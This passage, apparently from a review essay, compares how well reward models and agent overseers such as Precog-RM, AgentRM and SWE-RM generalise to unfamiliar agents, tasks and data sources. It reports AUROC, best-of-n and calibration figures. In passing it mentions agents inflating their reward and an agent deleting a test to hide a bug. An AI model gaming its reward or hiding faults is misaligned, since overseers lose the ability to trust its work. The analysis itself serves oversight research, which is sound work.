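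Zhou and Li also phrased each question in three ways. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers in the same order under all three phrasings in only 58% of cases. A much larger language model, instructed to rank the answers, had almost the same accuracy but was consistent in only 16% of cases. The questions and answers were all machine-written, so the figures might differ for real users.

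### More preferences and more varied ones

The obvious remedy for poor coverage is more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. People checked some of the pairs and language models guided by human preferences judged others, with repeated searches for pairs on which the current reward model did badly. Zhou and Li tested one of these models alongside an earlier Skywork model built on a language model of the same type and size. The new model had a pairwise accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 64.7% for the old one, and picked the right answer out of four 46.6% of the time, compared with 42.1%. The comparison doesn't show whether the quantity of data, its quality or the method of choosing it helped, because all three had changed.

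*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. The researchers took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and trained only a final scoring layer on the same fixed language model. They tested every version on UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave lower accuracy than training on SHP, which comes from Reddit replies. The two weaker versions had learned fairly large differences in reward between good and bad answers, but their training pairs were poorly connected to the comparisons in the test. With the number of pairs held constant, the source still mattered. (Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.)

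A developer with a mixed collection could also give some examples more weight than others. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies this idea to reward models, because preference data come from many sources and often rely on error-prone judgements by language models. But the weights have to suit some target data. If the target contains only current answers, nothing in the method favours examples that would help with future ones.

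### Answers from a newer model

Held-out pairs usually come from the same models as the training pairs and contain the same kinds of mistake. Suppose older models mostly make arithmetic mistakes on maths problems. A reward model trained on their answers can do well on held-out pairs by checking the arithmetic, but it will miss the errors of a newer model that calculates correctly and misreads the question. A held-out test from the training source shows whether a model has learned that source's preferences, but only a test from another source shows whether those preferences remain useful elsewhere. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes the same distinction.

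Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on maths problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Every pair of answers contained a correct and an incorrect one from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model wrote which answer.

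All the judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers kept a question for a model only if that model's 20 attempts included both correct and incorrect answers. This removed many easy questions from the newer models' pairs and many hard ones from the older models' pairs. A better comparison gives the same newer answers to judges with different training. Training on newer answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, although part of the gain may come from practice on harder questions.

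Judges trained on newer answers remained about as good at judging older ones, so a developer loses little by updating the data. Training an old judge further on new answers also worked, and for two of the three language models it almost matched training from scratch. But nearly all the judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. The small drop in performance that LeVine and colleagues found with unfamiliar prompts therefore doesn't generalise to every task. Judging maths requires understanding the problem, whereas their reward model could apparently choose between summaries without relying much on the text being summarised.

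There is also evidence that a reward can remain accurate on a new model's answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true success rate, so the new model did not learn to inflate its score. However, the fifth model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so this doesn't show that the reward would remain accurate for a much more capable one. A steady average can also hide individual answers that score too high.

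### From one answer to many steps

None of these gaps can be carried over directly to agents. A researcher testing single answers can change the response and keep the prompt fixed. But an agent's first action affects what it sees next, so from the second step onwards a new policy brings new situations as well as new actions. An agent's mistakes can also accumulate. If it edits the wrong file, it may spend the next thirty steps working on a broken program, a state that doesn't occur in any set of single answers.

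The gaps could be larger for agents for these reasons, but they could also be smaller, because a trajectory often includes error messages and test results that give an overseer evidence a bare answer lacks. Only testing overseers on multi-step trajectories can show which effect is stronger.

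## Tests on agents and tasks the overseer has not seen

An overseer may have to judge a new agent on familiar tasks or a familiar agent on new tasks, and a test that changes both can't show which change caused the overseer's errors. Gill and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Their overseer, Precog-RM, judged an unfamiliar agent nearly as well as a familiar one, provided its training data included attempts by two other agents. On an unfamiliar benchmark, it did worse than the same network with random weights. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite about new tasks, since their reward model improved an agent's results on five of six tasks that were not in the reward model's training data.

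### Scoring by distance

Precog-RM first uses a fixed language model to turn each action and observation into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, then reduces the whole trajectory to a single point z in a 128-dimensional space.

To score an attempt, Precog-RM needs other attempts at the same task whose outcomes are known. It averages the points of the successes to get c₁ and those of the failures to get c₀. If d is the distance between two points, the score is

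p(success) = e^(−d(z, c₁)) / ( e^(−d(z, c₁)) + e^(−d(z, c₀)) )

An attempt that is 1 away from the average success and 2 away from the average failure therefore scores 0.73. In each training round, the program picks one task, uses four successes and four failures as the labelled examples, and scores eight other attempts. It then adjusts the transformer so those attempts move closer to the correct average.

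Unlike the other overseers described so far, Precog-RM needs labelled attempts at the task it is judging. In the tests on unfamiliar agents and benchmarks, it had four labelled successes and four labelled failures by the same agent at the same task. These agents and benchmarks were unfamiliar only in that the transformer's training data left them out. Precog-RM could not score a patch for the time-zone bug until somebody had labelled at least one successful and one failed patch for it. Such labels are easy to get in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts each task many times and a program checks the results, but hard to get when a user makes a request that nobody has made before. More labels also improved its judgements on customer-service tasks, where AUROC rose from 0.871 with one labelled attempt of each kind to 0.926 with eight.

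The transformer gets no information about the order of the steps, so shuffling them leaves the score unchanged. An agent that runs the tests and then edits the code would get the same score as one that edits first, if the text of each step were the same. When Gill and colleagues tried adding the order, AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.814.

### Unfamiliar agents

The experiment used three benchmarks: τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (requests that require several function calls) and AgentClinic (simulated medical diagnosis). Three agents, built on DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini, made 50 attempts at each task. Gill and colleagues set aside a third of the tasks for testing and formed 25 training pools from the rest, ranging from one agent on one benchmark to all three agents on all three benchmarks. They trained Precog-RM three times on each pool.

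The table gives AUROC on the test tasks, averaged over the benchmarks. The first column of results also averages over the two choices of other agent.

| Agent under test | Trained on one other agent | Trained on both others | Trained on this agent only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.817 | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
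| GPT-5-mini | 0.795 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.858 | 0.865 |

Adding a second agent to the training data closed more than half the gap between how well the overseer judged unfamiliar and familiar agents. Performance fell most when the agent left out of training was DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest of the three on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks. Developers are likely to have to judge a better agent with an overseer trained on older ones, so this result could matter in practice, but three agents are too few to establish a pattern.

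Gill and colleagues credit the gain to the variety of agents, because every agent attempted the same tasks. They are probably mostly right, but the training pools did not contain exactly the same tasks. A task entered an agent's pool only if that agent had at least eight successes and eight failures on it. On BFCLv3, 36 tasks passed this filter for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding DeepSeek's attempts to GPT-5-mini's therefore brought in at least 57 new tasks as well as a second agent. Every pool got the same number of training rounds, so longer training can't explain the gain.

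A very different overseer lost a similar amount on unfamiliar agents. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each trajectory to a sequence of step types, such as a search or a message to the user, and recorded which types followed which. A classifier then predicted failure from features such as how often the agent was in each state and how unusual its transitions were. On τ²-Bench, with four other language models, the mean AUROC was 0.877 when the training and test attempts came from the same model and 0.786 when they came from different models. Results for individual pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.99, so the average poorly predicts how well the classifier will work on any particular replacement model.

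But this AUROC pools attempts at different tasks, which can be misleading, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. In their example, an agent solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten, and a predictor that used only these success rates got a pooled AUROC of 0.90. In two of their collections, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind pooled AUROC were between different tasks.

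Mixing agents causes a similar problem. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) compared attempts by seven models at the same software issues. Within an issue, a score based only on each model's overall failure rate reached an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors that read the first 20 steps reached about 0.61. When the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed, those predictors did worse than chance, which suggests they had largely learned to recognise the models. Precog-RM can't benefit from either effect, because Gill and colleagues compare only attempts by the same agent at the same task.

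Its scores of around 0.86 are therefore impressive, but they owe much to the labelled attempts. Without labels for the task, the predictors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested on early steps mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 by the same strict measure. Even with complete trajectories, one of their predictors reached only 0.587 on a collection covering ten domains. The benchmarks and methods differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Precog-RM with random weights is a better comparison.

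### Unfamiliar benchmarks

The untrained version of Precog-RM has the same structure and gets the same eight labelled attempts, but its transformer weights are random. It still works fairly well because the embeddings already carry meaning and the random weights roughly preserve which trajectories are similar, so an attempt that resembles the labelled successes usually ends up near them.

In one training run, Gill and colleagues trained the network on Qwen's attempts at τ²-Bench. On new tasks from that benchmark, training raised AUROC from 0.826 to 0.906. On the other two benchmarks, it lowered AUROC from 0.740 to 0.687. A single run could be a fluke, but the main experiment, with three runs per pool and all three agents in every pool, gave the same result:

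| Training data | τ²-Bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 | 0.771 |
| One other benchmark | 0.780 | 0.761 | 0.618 | 0.720 |
| Both other benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 | 0.734 |
| The same benchmark | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.865 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 | 0.856 |

All the test tasks were new, including those in the last two rows. Precog-RM therefore handles an unfamiliar customer request if it has trained on other customer requests, but it fails when the kind of work changes.

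The labelled attempts show which attempts at the new task succeeded, so the problem can't simply be a wrong criterion for success, as it was for the plant-watering robot with cacti. It must be how the transformer arranges the trajectories. Training enlarges the differences that separated success from failure on the old benchmark and shrinks others. A transformer trained on customer service, for instance, might learn to respond strongly to whether the agent looked up a booking before changing it, and to ignore the exact wording of a question. If a diagnosis depends on that wording, good and bad interviews end up close together, and the overseer can't separate them reliably, whatever labels it is given.

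The effect of longer training supports this explanation. The training run described above lasted 4,000 rounds, and Gill and colleagues also tried 800 and 8,000:

| Training rounds | Same benchmark | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.826 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| 4,000 | 0.906 | 0.687 |
| 8,000 | 0.891 | 0.661 |

Each row comes from one run, so small differences mean little, but performance on the other benchmarks fell at every step. A developer who chose how long to train by testing only on the familiar benchmark would have picked 4,000 rounds and missed the loss on the others.

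On unfamiliar agents, training on one other agent gave 0.795, barely better than the untrained average of 0.771, while training on two gave 0.835. The second agent thus added 0.040, whereas a second training benchmark added 0.014 on unfamiliar benchmarks. But two benchmarks provide very little variety, and these two have little in common with each other, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with twenty. It does show that one overseer can cover several kinds of work with little loss in performance. The version trained on all three benchmarks was at most 0.015 worse on any of them than the version trained on that benchmark alone.

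### Outcomes that the visible steps do not decide

AgentClinic was the hardest benchmark even for the overseer trained on it. A doctor agent interviews a simulated patient, may order tests, and then gives a diagnosis. The agent can often reach the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, regardless of what it learns in the interview. When Gill and colleagues removed the option of ordering tests, the success rate did not clearly drop in 62% to 83% of the cases, depending on the agent. They excluded those cases when testing overseers, so the scores in the tables cover only the rest.

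Chance also plays a part. For a sample of cases, the researchers had the same agent make its final diagnosis ten more times from the same interview. After 17% to 34% of the interviews, between 20% and 80% of the new diagnoses were correct, so the same interview could easily lead to either outcome. Even an overseer that predicted the exact chance of success after every interview would have an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95 for these agents. Precog-RM's was 0.79, well below that limit, so chance is only part of the explanation. A newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was consistently right or consistently wrong after 95% of its interviews, which raised the limit to 0.99 and should make the interviews of such an agent easier to judge.

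Gill and colleagues excluded the agent's written reasoning from Precog-RM's input after a test on τ²-Bench with Qwen, the only one of their agents whose reasoning they could see. For this test, they fitted simple classifiers separately to each task instead of using Precog-RM. AUROC was 0.910 with actions and observations, 0.906 with the reasoning added, and 0.886 with the reasoning alone. The reasoning therefore predicted success well but mostly duplicated the information in the actions and observations.

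This may not hold for medical diagnosis. Success on τ²-Bench depends on what the agent does to a database and what it tells the customer, both of which appear in the record, whereas a doctor agent may settle on a diagnosis in its reasoning. The labels also recorded only whether the agent succeeded, and an overseer that has to tell whether an agent deleted a test by mistake or to hide a bug might benefit more from the reasoning.

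Xia and colleagues got a similar result with an overseer that reads the text directly. Removing the agent's thoughts lowered the average task score from 61.5 to 61.1, and removing the observations lowered it to 61.2. Removing both lowered it to 58.3, so each seems to make up for the loss of the other.

### Three reward models from a small agent's attempts

Xia and colleagues trained reward models on three tasks: shopping on an imitation website (WebShop), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). The agent and the reward models started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In the main tests, the agent made five attempts and an overseer chose one.

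They built the overseer in three ways. For the explicit reward model, a fine-tuned version of the agent explored each task as a branching tree, trying several actions from promising situations and continuing to the end of the task. The value of a situation is roughly the average final reward of the continuations from it, so a situation gets 0.5 if half its continuations succeed. The reward model learned to predict this value. The implicit reward model, which derives its scores as DPO does, learned only from the final rewards of 16 complete attempts per task. The third overseer was the language model itself, instructed to choose the best attempt without any training as an overseer.

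These are the results on six tasks that were not in the training data. Most scores measure the percentage of the task completed.

| New task | One attempt | Explicit | Implicit | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
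| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Looking things up with tools | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Carrying out operations with tools | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Average | 47.0 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 49.8 |

The explicit reward model beat the single attempt by 9.7 points on average. But part of this difference may not come from its judgement, because the single attempt always used the most probable next word, while the five attempts were sampled randomly. The results don't include a random choice among the five for comparison. On the planning puzzles, all three overseers did worse than the single attempt, perhaps because random sampling produces worse plans. In the maze, the untrained judge raised the score from 52 to 72, and the explicit reward model added a further 8 points, which is two of the 25 mazes.

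Comparing the explicit reward model with the untrained judge shows more fairly what training added, since both chose from five attempts. The explicit model scored 6.9 points higher on average and did better on five of the six tasks. The implicit model scored slightly lower than the judge, which is consistent with the weakness of implicit reward models on unfamiliar text.

### From a small agent to a larger one

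Xia and colleagues then used the explicit reward model, without further training, to choose among attempts by other agents. The average score of an agent with 70 billion parameters rose by 12.6 points. They see this as evidence that experience from a weak agent can improve a stronger one, and that stronger agents benefit more. Separating the tasks that the reward model had trained on from the new ones changes the picture:

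| Agent | Average gain on the three training tasks | Average gain on the six new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 19.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| AgentGen (a fine-tuned Llama 3, 8 billion) | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The larger Llama's advantage came entirely from the training tasks. On the new tasks it gained slightly less than the 8-billion-parameter agent, although it had less room to improve because it started at 60 and the smaller agent started at 47. The reward model remained useful for a more capable agent, but it isn't clear that it was more useful than it had been for the smaller one.

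One bad result mostly explains why Qwen2.5 gained little on new tasks. When it used tools to look things up, its score fell from 80.0 with one attempt to 48.3 when the reward model chose the best of five. The same reward model had raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on that task. Weak sampled attempts may have contributed to the drop, but it could also reflect the reward model's difficulty in judging a new agent and a new task together. In the theory of missing data, the factors for new prompts and a new policy multiply.

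### Whether the two studies disagree about new tasks

Training on other tasks appeared to help one overseer and harm the other, but best-of-five gains and AUROC aren't comparable, because a gain also depends on how much the five attempts vary and how good the single attempt was. Xia and colleagues also report a measure closer to AUROC. They paired situations in which the agent's progress differed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted how often the reward model scored the better one higher. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure, as it does on AUROC.

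On the six new tasks, the explicit reward model judged 72% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 62% for the untrained judge. Its accuracy ranged from 58% for carrying out operations with tools to 95% in the maze. Precog-RM's AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.72 after training on one other benchmark and 0.73 after training on two. The two models' scores are similar partly by coincidence, because one set of pairs consists of situations within tasks and leaves out close calls, while the other consists of finished attempts. Both models did better than chance, but worse than Precog-RM does on familiar benchmarks.

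The studies differ more in what they compare the trained overseer with. Without training, Precog-RM can still use eight labelled attempts at the same task, which alone give an AUROC of 0.77. The untrained judge in the other study had only a small language model's general knowledge. Learning from other tasks can therefore be better than having no examples but worse than having a few from the right task. That would make the two results compatible, though nobody has tested both overseers on the same tasks.

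Their designs could also produce a real difference. The trained part of Precog-RM has fewer than a million parameters, which start out random and are trained only on the benchmarks in the pool. The explicit reward model started from a language model already trained on text about mazes and text adventures, and it may have kept much of that knowledge. Some of its new tasks were also fairly similar to its training tasks. Xia and colleagues note that BabyAI, which showed one of the largest gains, resembles the household and science tasks. On less similar tasks there was little or no benefit. When the reward model picked one of five attempts, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.1% on one set of maths problems, rose from 48.4% to 49.2% on a harder set, and rose from 13.3% to 13.9% on programming contests. Xia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had acquired general reasoning abilities,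 but a random choice among the five attempts might have done about as well.

Training on a wider range of tasks seemed to help. The reward model trained on all three tasks beat those trained on a single task in most comparisons. But in a preliminary test, a model trained only on shopping raised the score on science experiments by 16.3 points, more than one trained on the experiments (14.4). A model trained only on household chores slightly lowered the scores on the other two tasks. Xia and colleagues suggest that this is because the household task was scored only as success or failure, while the others gave credit for partial progress. The three-task model also had more data than any of the single-task ones, and performance was still improving when the training set reached 353,000 situations, so its advantage may come as much from the amount of data as from the variety.

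## Changing the amount and mix of software-agent data

Xia and colleagues' reward model had more data when it had more tasks, so their results can't separate the effect of amount from the effect of variety. Shum and colleagues tested the two separately on one kind of work, fixing software bugs. They varied the number of trajectories, the agents and sources that supplied them, the ratio of successes to failures, and the maximum trajectory length the reward model could read. More data and longer inputs clearly helped. Mixing agents or sources made little difference, and many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

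### Training and testing SWE-RM

The team collected more than 400,000 trajectories from three agents, built on Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, and Claude Sonnet 4. About 100,000 were usable. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved because the tests for such tasks are often unfair. This also removes the hardest bugs.

SWE-RM, the resulting reward model, takes a trajectory and the final patch as input and outputs YES or NO. During training, the correct output is YES if the patch passed the tests. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it depends only on the ratio between the two. For example, if the model gives YES 60% and NO 20%, the score is 0.75.

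For testing, each agent made 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Choosing the best of 32, the finished SWE-RM raised Flash's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. These gains are large, but the differences between versions of the model are mostly 1 or 2 points, and one task is worth 0.2 points. If the choices of two equally good overseers led to different outcomes on 50 of the 500 tasks, the difference between their success rates would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from chance alone. Each version also has only one best-of-32 figure, with no estimate of how much retraining would change it.

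### Amount of training data

Overseers trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally chose better when they had more attempts to choose from, but extra attempts could worsen the choices of those trained on fewer than 5,000. Shum and colleagues suggest that a larger set of attempts is more likely to include one unlike the training data, and that a single wrongly high score is enough to make the overseer choose the wrong attempt.

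A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in half its attempts, and the overseer ranks every success above every failure, except that 2% of all attempts are failures it scores above everything else. From a sample of n attempts, the overseer picks a success if the sample contains at least one success and no overrated failure, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.48ⁿ.

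| Attempts | Chance of picking a success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 8 | 85% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 32 | 52% |

The overseer's AUROC is 0.96 throughout, because a success outscores 96% of failures. With 32 attempts it is still hardly better than random choice.

Calibration improved even more with more training data. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples, seven times the error with 100,000. An overseer that scored every attempt 0.5 would have had an error of at most 0.17 on either agent, so the scores from the model trained on 500 examples were much worse as probabilities than a constant 0.5. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 trajectories, though the scores continued to separate successes from failures more clearly.

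The larger training sets were also more varied. The team sampled evenly from all their agents and sources, so 500 trajectories could cover at most 500 tasks, while 100,000 could cover many more bugs and projects. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a judge would perform if trained on 100,000 attempts at the same 500 bugs.

Later results suggest that 5,000 is not a firm threshold. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used two older overseers to choose among 32 attempts by each of three agents. The overseers had learned from 2,636 and 3,321 trajectories, yet for every agent, both did better than a single attempt, by 2.9 to 5.9 points. They still fell far short of picking a successful attempt whenever there was one. For the smallest agent, the better overseer reached 55.9%, while at least one attempt succeeded on 76.0% of tasks. *SWE-World* (2026) compared the same two overseers on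 samples of up to eight attempts. One stopped improving at about five attempts, and the other fluctuated after three.

By contrast, selecting attempts with a critic that Wang and colleagues trained on 4,238 benchmark trajectories was worse than choosing at random. On 148 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the critic's choice from eight succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Its AUROC was 0.59, slightly above guessing. The critic had 4 billion parameters, while the two older overseers had 14 and 32 billion, so the size of the language model may matter as well as the amount of data.

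### Mixing agents

In the next experiment, the training attempts came from the agent under test, from Claude Sonnet 4, or from both. All the attempts were at tasks from SWE-rebench.

| Training attempts | Flash: AUROC | Flash: best-of-32 | Max: AUROC | Max: best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 0.785 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 71.0% |
| Claude only | 0.778 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 70.6% |
| Mixed | 0.804 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 70.2% |

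Shum and colleagues conclude that mixing helps the overseer generalise. Mixing raised AUROC by about 0.02 on both agents, which modestly supports this conclusion. The best-of-32 results don't support it, since mixing gave the highest result for Flash and the lowest for Max. The differences amount to five tasks for one agent and four for the other.

The Claude row measures how well the overseer handles a new agent, which the mixed row doesn't because its data include attempts by the agent under test. The Claude row shows almost no loss compared with training on the agent's own attempts. Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on unfamiliar agents, but their overseer started with random weights, while this one started as a 30-billion-parameter language model that could already read code.

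Another test used attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, an agent that supplied none of the training data. The finished SWE-RM had an AUROC of 0.748 and a best-of-32 result of 48.8%, compared with 0.732 and 44.6% for the best older learned overseer.

A critic that helps with one agent can do worse than random choice with another. Wang and colleagues trained a critic on outcomes from real projects as well as benchmarks. When it chose from four attempts, it beat random choice by 7.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell 8.1 points below it for Claude Opus 4.5. Combining the two agents' attempts gave a gain of 5.7 points with eight attempts, which hid the poor result for Opus.

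### Mixing sources

The main sources of tasks were SWE-rebench and SWE-Gym, which use issues from real projects, and SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into working programs automatically.

| Training source | Flash: AUROC | Flash: best-of-32 | Max: AUROC | Max: best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 61.2% | 0.774 | 71.8% |
| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 58.4% | 0.736 | 70.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 58.8% | 0.742 | 71.4% |
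| SWE-Gym + SWE-smith | 0.813 | 60.2% | 0.772 | 72.0% |
| SWE-Gym + SWE-rebench | 0.802 | 61.0% | 0.762 | 71.2% |
| SWE-rebench + SWE-smith | 0.807 | 59.6% | 0.765 | 71.4% |
| All three | 0.807 | 61.2% | 0.766 | 71.8% |

Training on SWE-rebench alone gave the highest AUROC for both agents. Only one combination beat it at selection, by one task for Max. The best evidence for mixing is that the two weaker sources combined nearly matched SWE-rebench.

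The team chose all three sources for the final model, partly because they found that adding SWE-smith and SWE-Gym improved calibration. Adding both reduced calibration error from 0.076 to 0.067 for Flash and from 0.048 to 0.033 for Max. But adding only SWE-smith raised it to 0.138 for Flash and 0.107 for Max, so mixing sources does not reliably improve calibration.

All these versions were tested on SWE-benchVerified, which, like SWE-rebench, consists of real issues. SWE-rebench may have done best because of this similarity. If so, a mixture could still be better for work unlike either. Finding out would require testing the same overseers on several kinds of software task.

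Hu and Chong give results by source for an overseer trained on a mixture. Its accuracy was 82% on SWE-smith, 78% on SWE-rebench and 62% on R2E-Gym. But about two-thirds of the attempts in each source were successes, so always answering YES would have scored 68% on R2E-Gym, more than the overseer did. A fairer measure is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, which was 76% on SWE-smith, 78% on SWE-rebench and 60% on R2E-Gym. Hu and Chong suggest that the overseer did worst on R2E-Gym because that source had the least data. However, SWE-smith had more than twice as many test trajectories as SWE-rebench, and probably a similar advantage in training, but the overseer did no better on it by the fairer measure. The amount of data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences.

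The quality of a source's tests may matter more than its size. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, argue this for agents that work through a command line. They found problems such as weak or mismatched tests in more than 60% of one large collection of training tasks. After filtering, they used fewer than 30% of the tasks, yet the average gain from reinforcement learning more than doubled on one benchmark. They also penalised repetitive behaviour, so filtering may not explain all of the improvement. They used tests to reward agents directly, but tests also supply the labels for overseers such as SWE-RM, which would learn the wrong standard from bad tests.

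### Ratio of successes to failures

With the total amount of data fixed, two successes for every failure gave the best overall results:

| Successes to failures | AUROC: Flash | AUROC: Max | Calibration error: Flash | Calibration error: Max | Best-of-32: Flash | Best-of-32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
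| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The exception is Max's best-of-32 result, which was highest with four failures for every success. The team had too few successes to try success-to-failure ratios above 2:1, so the best ratio could be higher.

The clearest effect is on calibration, and much of it probably comes from a difference in success rates. At 1:8, only 11% of the training examples are successes, while Max succeeds 67% of the time. An overseer that learned to expect 11% would be wrong by about 0.56 on average, close to the measured 0.541. (The ratio can't explain everything, because 1:2 had worse calibration than 1:4 for both agents.)

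A developer can correct this kind of error without retraining. Changing the ratio of successes to failures from 1:8 to 2:1 multiplies the odds of success by 16. A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.43, which become 6.9, so the corrected score is 0.87. The correction keeps the attempts in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. But the developer has to know how often the new agent succeeds, which is usually part of what the overseer is meant to find out.

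Other teams have not adopted the 2:1 ratio. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites this recipe but allows up to four failures for every success. Hu and Chong balanced successes and failures in the main stage of training, and their overseer recognised 85% of successes but only 64% of failures. They plan to test other ratios.

### Trajectories too long to read

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. In Shum and colleagues' experiment, this limit determined how many attempts received a score:

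| Tokens the overseer can read | Trajectories it can score | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

Most earlier overseers for coding agents could read about 32,000 tokens. With that limit, selection did hardly better than Max's single-attempt success rate of 67.0%, because a correct patch can't be chosen if its trajectory is too long to score. The last increase, from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, made only another 0.5% of trajectories readable but added 1.4 points, or seven tasks. This may be because very long attempts are concentrated on a few hard tasks, but a difference that small could also be chance.

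Accuracy figures can leave out this gap in coverage. An AUROC calculated on the readable 12.5% could be excellent, but it would not measure performance on the other 87.5%, which are the longest attempts and probably include many of the hardest bugs. A report of an overseer's accuracy should therefore also give the share of trajectories it could score.

The older SWE-Gym overseer, which can read only 32,000 tokens, had almost the same reported AUROC as SWE-RM on Flash's attempts (0.776 compared with 0.783), but a much lower best-of-32 result (51.2% compared with 62.0%). Its best-of-32 result was even slightly below that of a single attempt. Its calibration was also worse, but calibration doesn't affect which attempt scores highest if the order stays the same, so the reading limit is a more likely cause of the low best-of-32 result.

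Truncating trajectories makes the gap harder to see. Wang and colleagues kept only the last 64,000 tokens of each stretch of work. More than a tenth of the stretches from real users were longer than that, so the critic scored them without their beginnings, where the user's request normally is.

### Older overseers on another test set

Zeng and colleagues tested several older overseers on 776 trajectories, half of them successful, from several models in two software frameworks. They took 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. Two of the overseers also appear in the SWE-RM experiments:

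| Overseer | AUROC in Shum and colleagues' test | Zeng and colleagues: Verified | Zeng and colleagues: Multi-SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.718 to 0.776 | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| DeepSWE | 0.732 to 0.758 | 0.667 | 0.629 |

Having equal numbers of successes and failures can't by itself explain the lower figures on Verified, because AUROC doesn't depend on that ratio. The wider range of agents and frameworks or the choice of attempts may be responsible. The same overseer's AUROC can differ by 0.1 or more between two test sets drawn from one benchmark, which is several times the effect of mixing agents. The test did not include SWE-RM, so SWE-RM's score on these trajectories is unknown.

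Zeng and colleagues' overseer, Dockerless, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on Verified and 0.721 on Multi-SWE-bench after learning from only 3,700 issues. It has the important advantage of seeing a correct patch for the same bug. It writes two to four questions about what a correct fix must do, sends helper agents to search the program for answers, and then judges the new patch. Without the questions, its AUROC on Verified was still 0.783, so most of its lead came from the rest of the design. A small training set may be enough when a correct solution is available for comparison, but a developer with a new bug doesn't have that solution.

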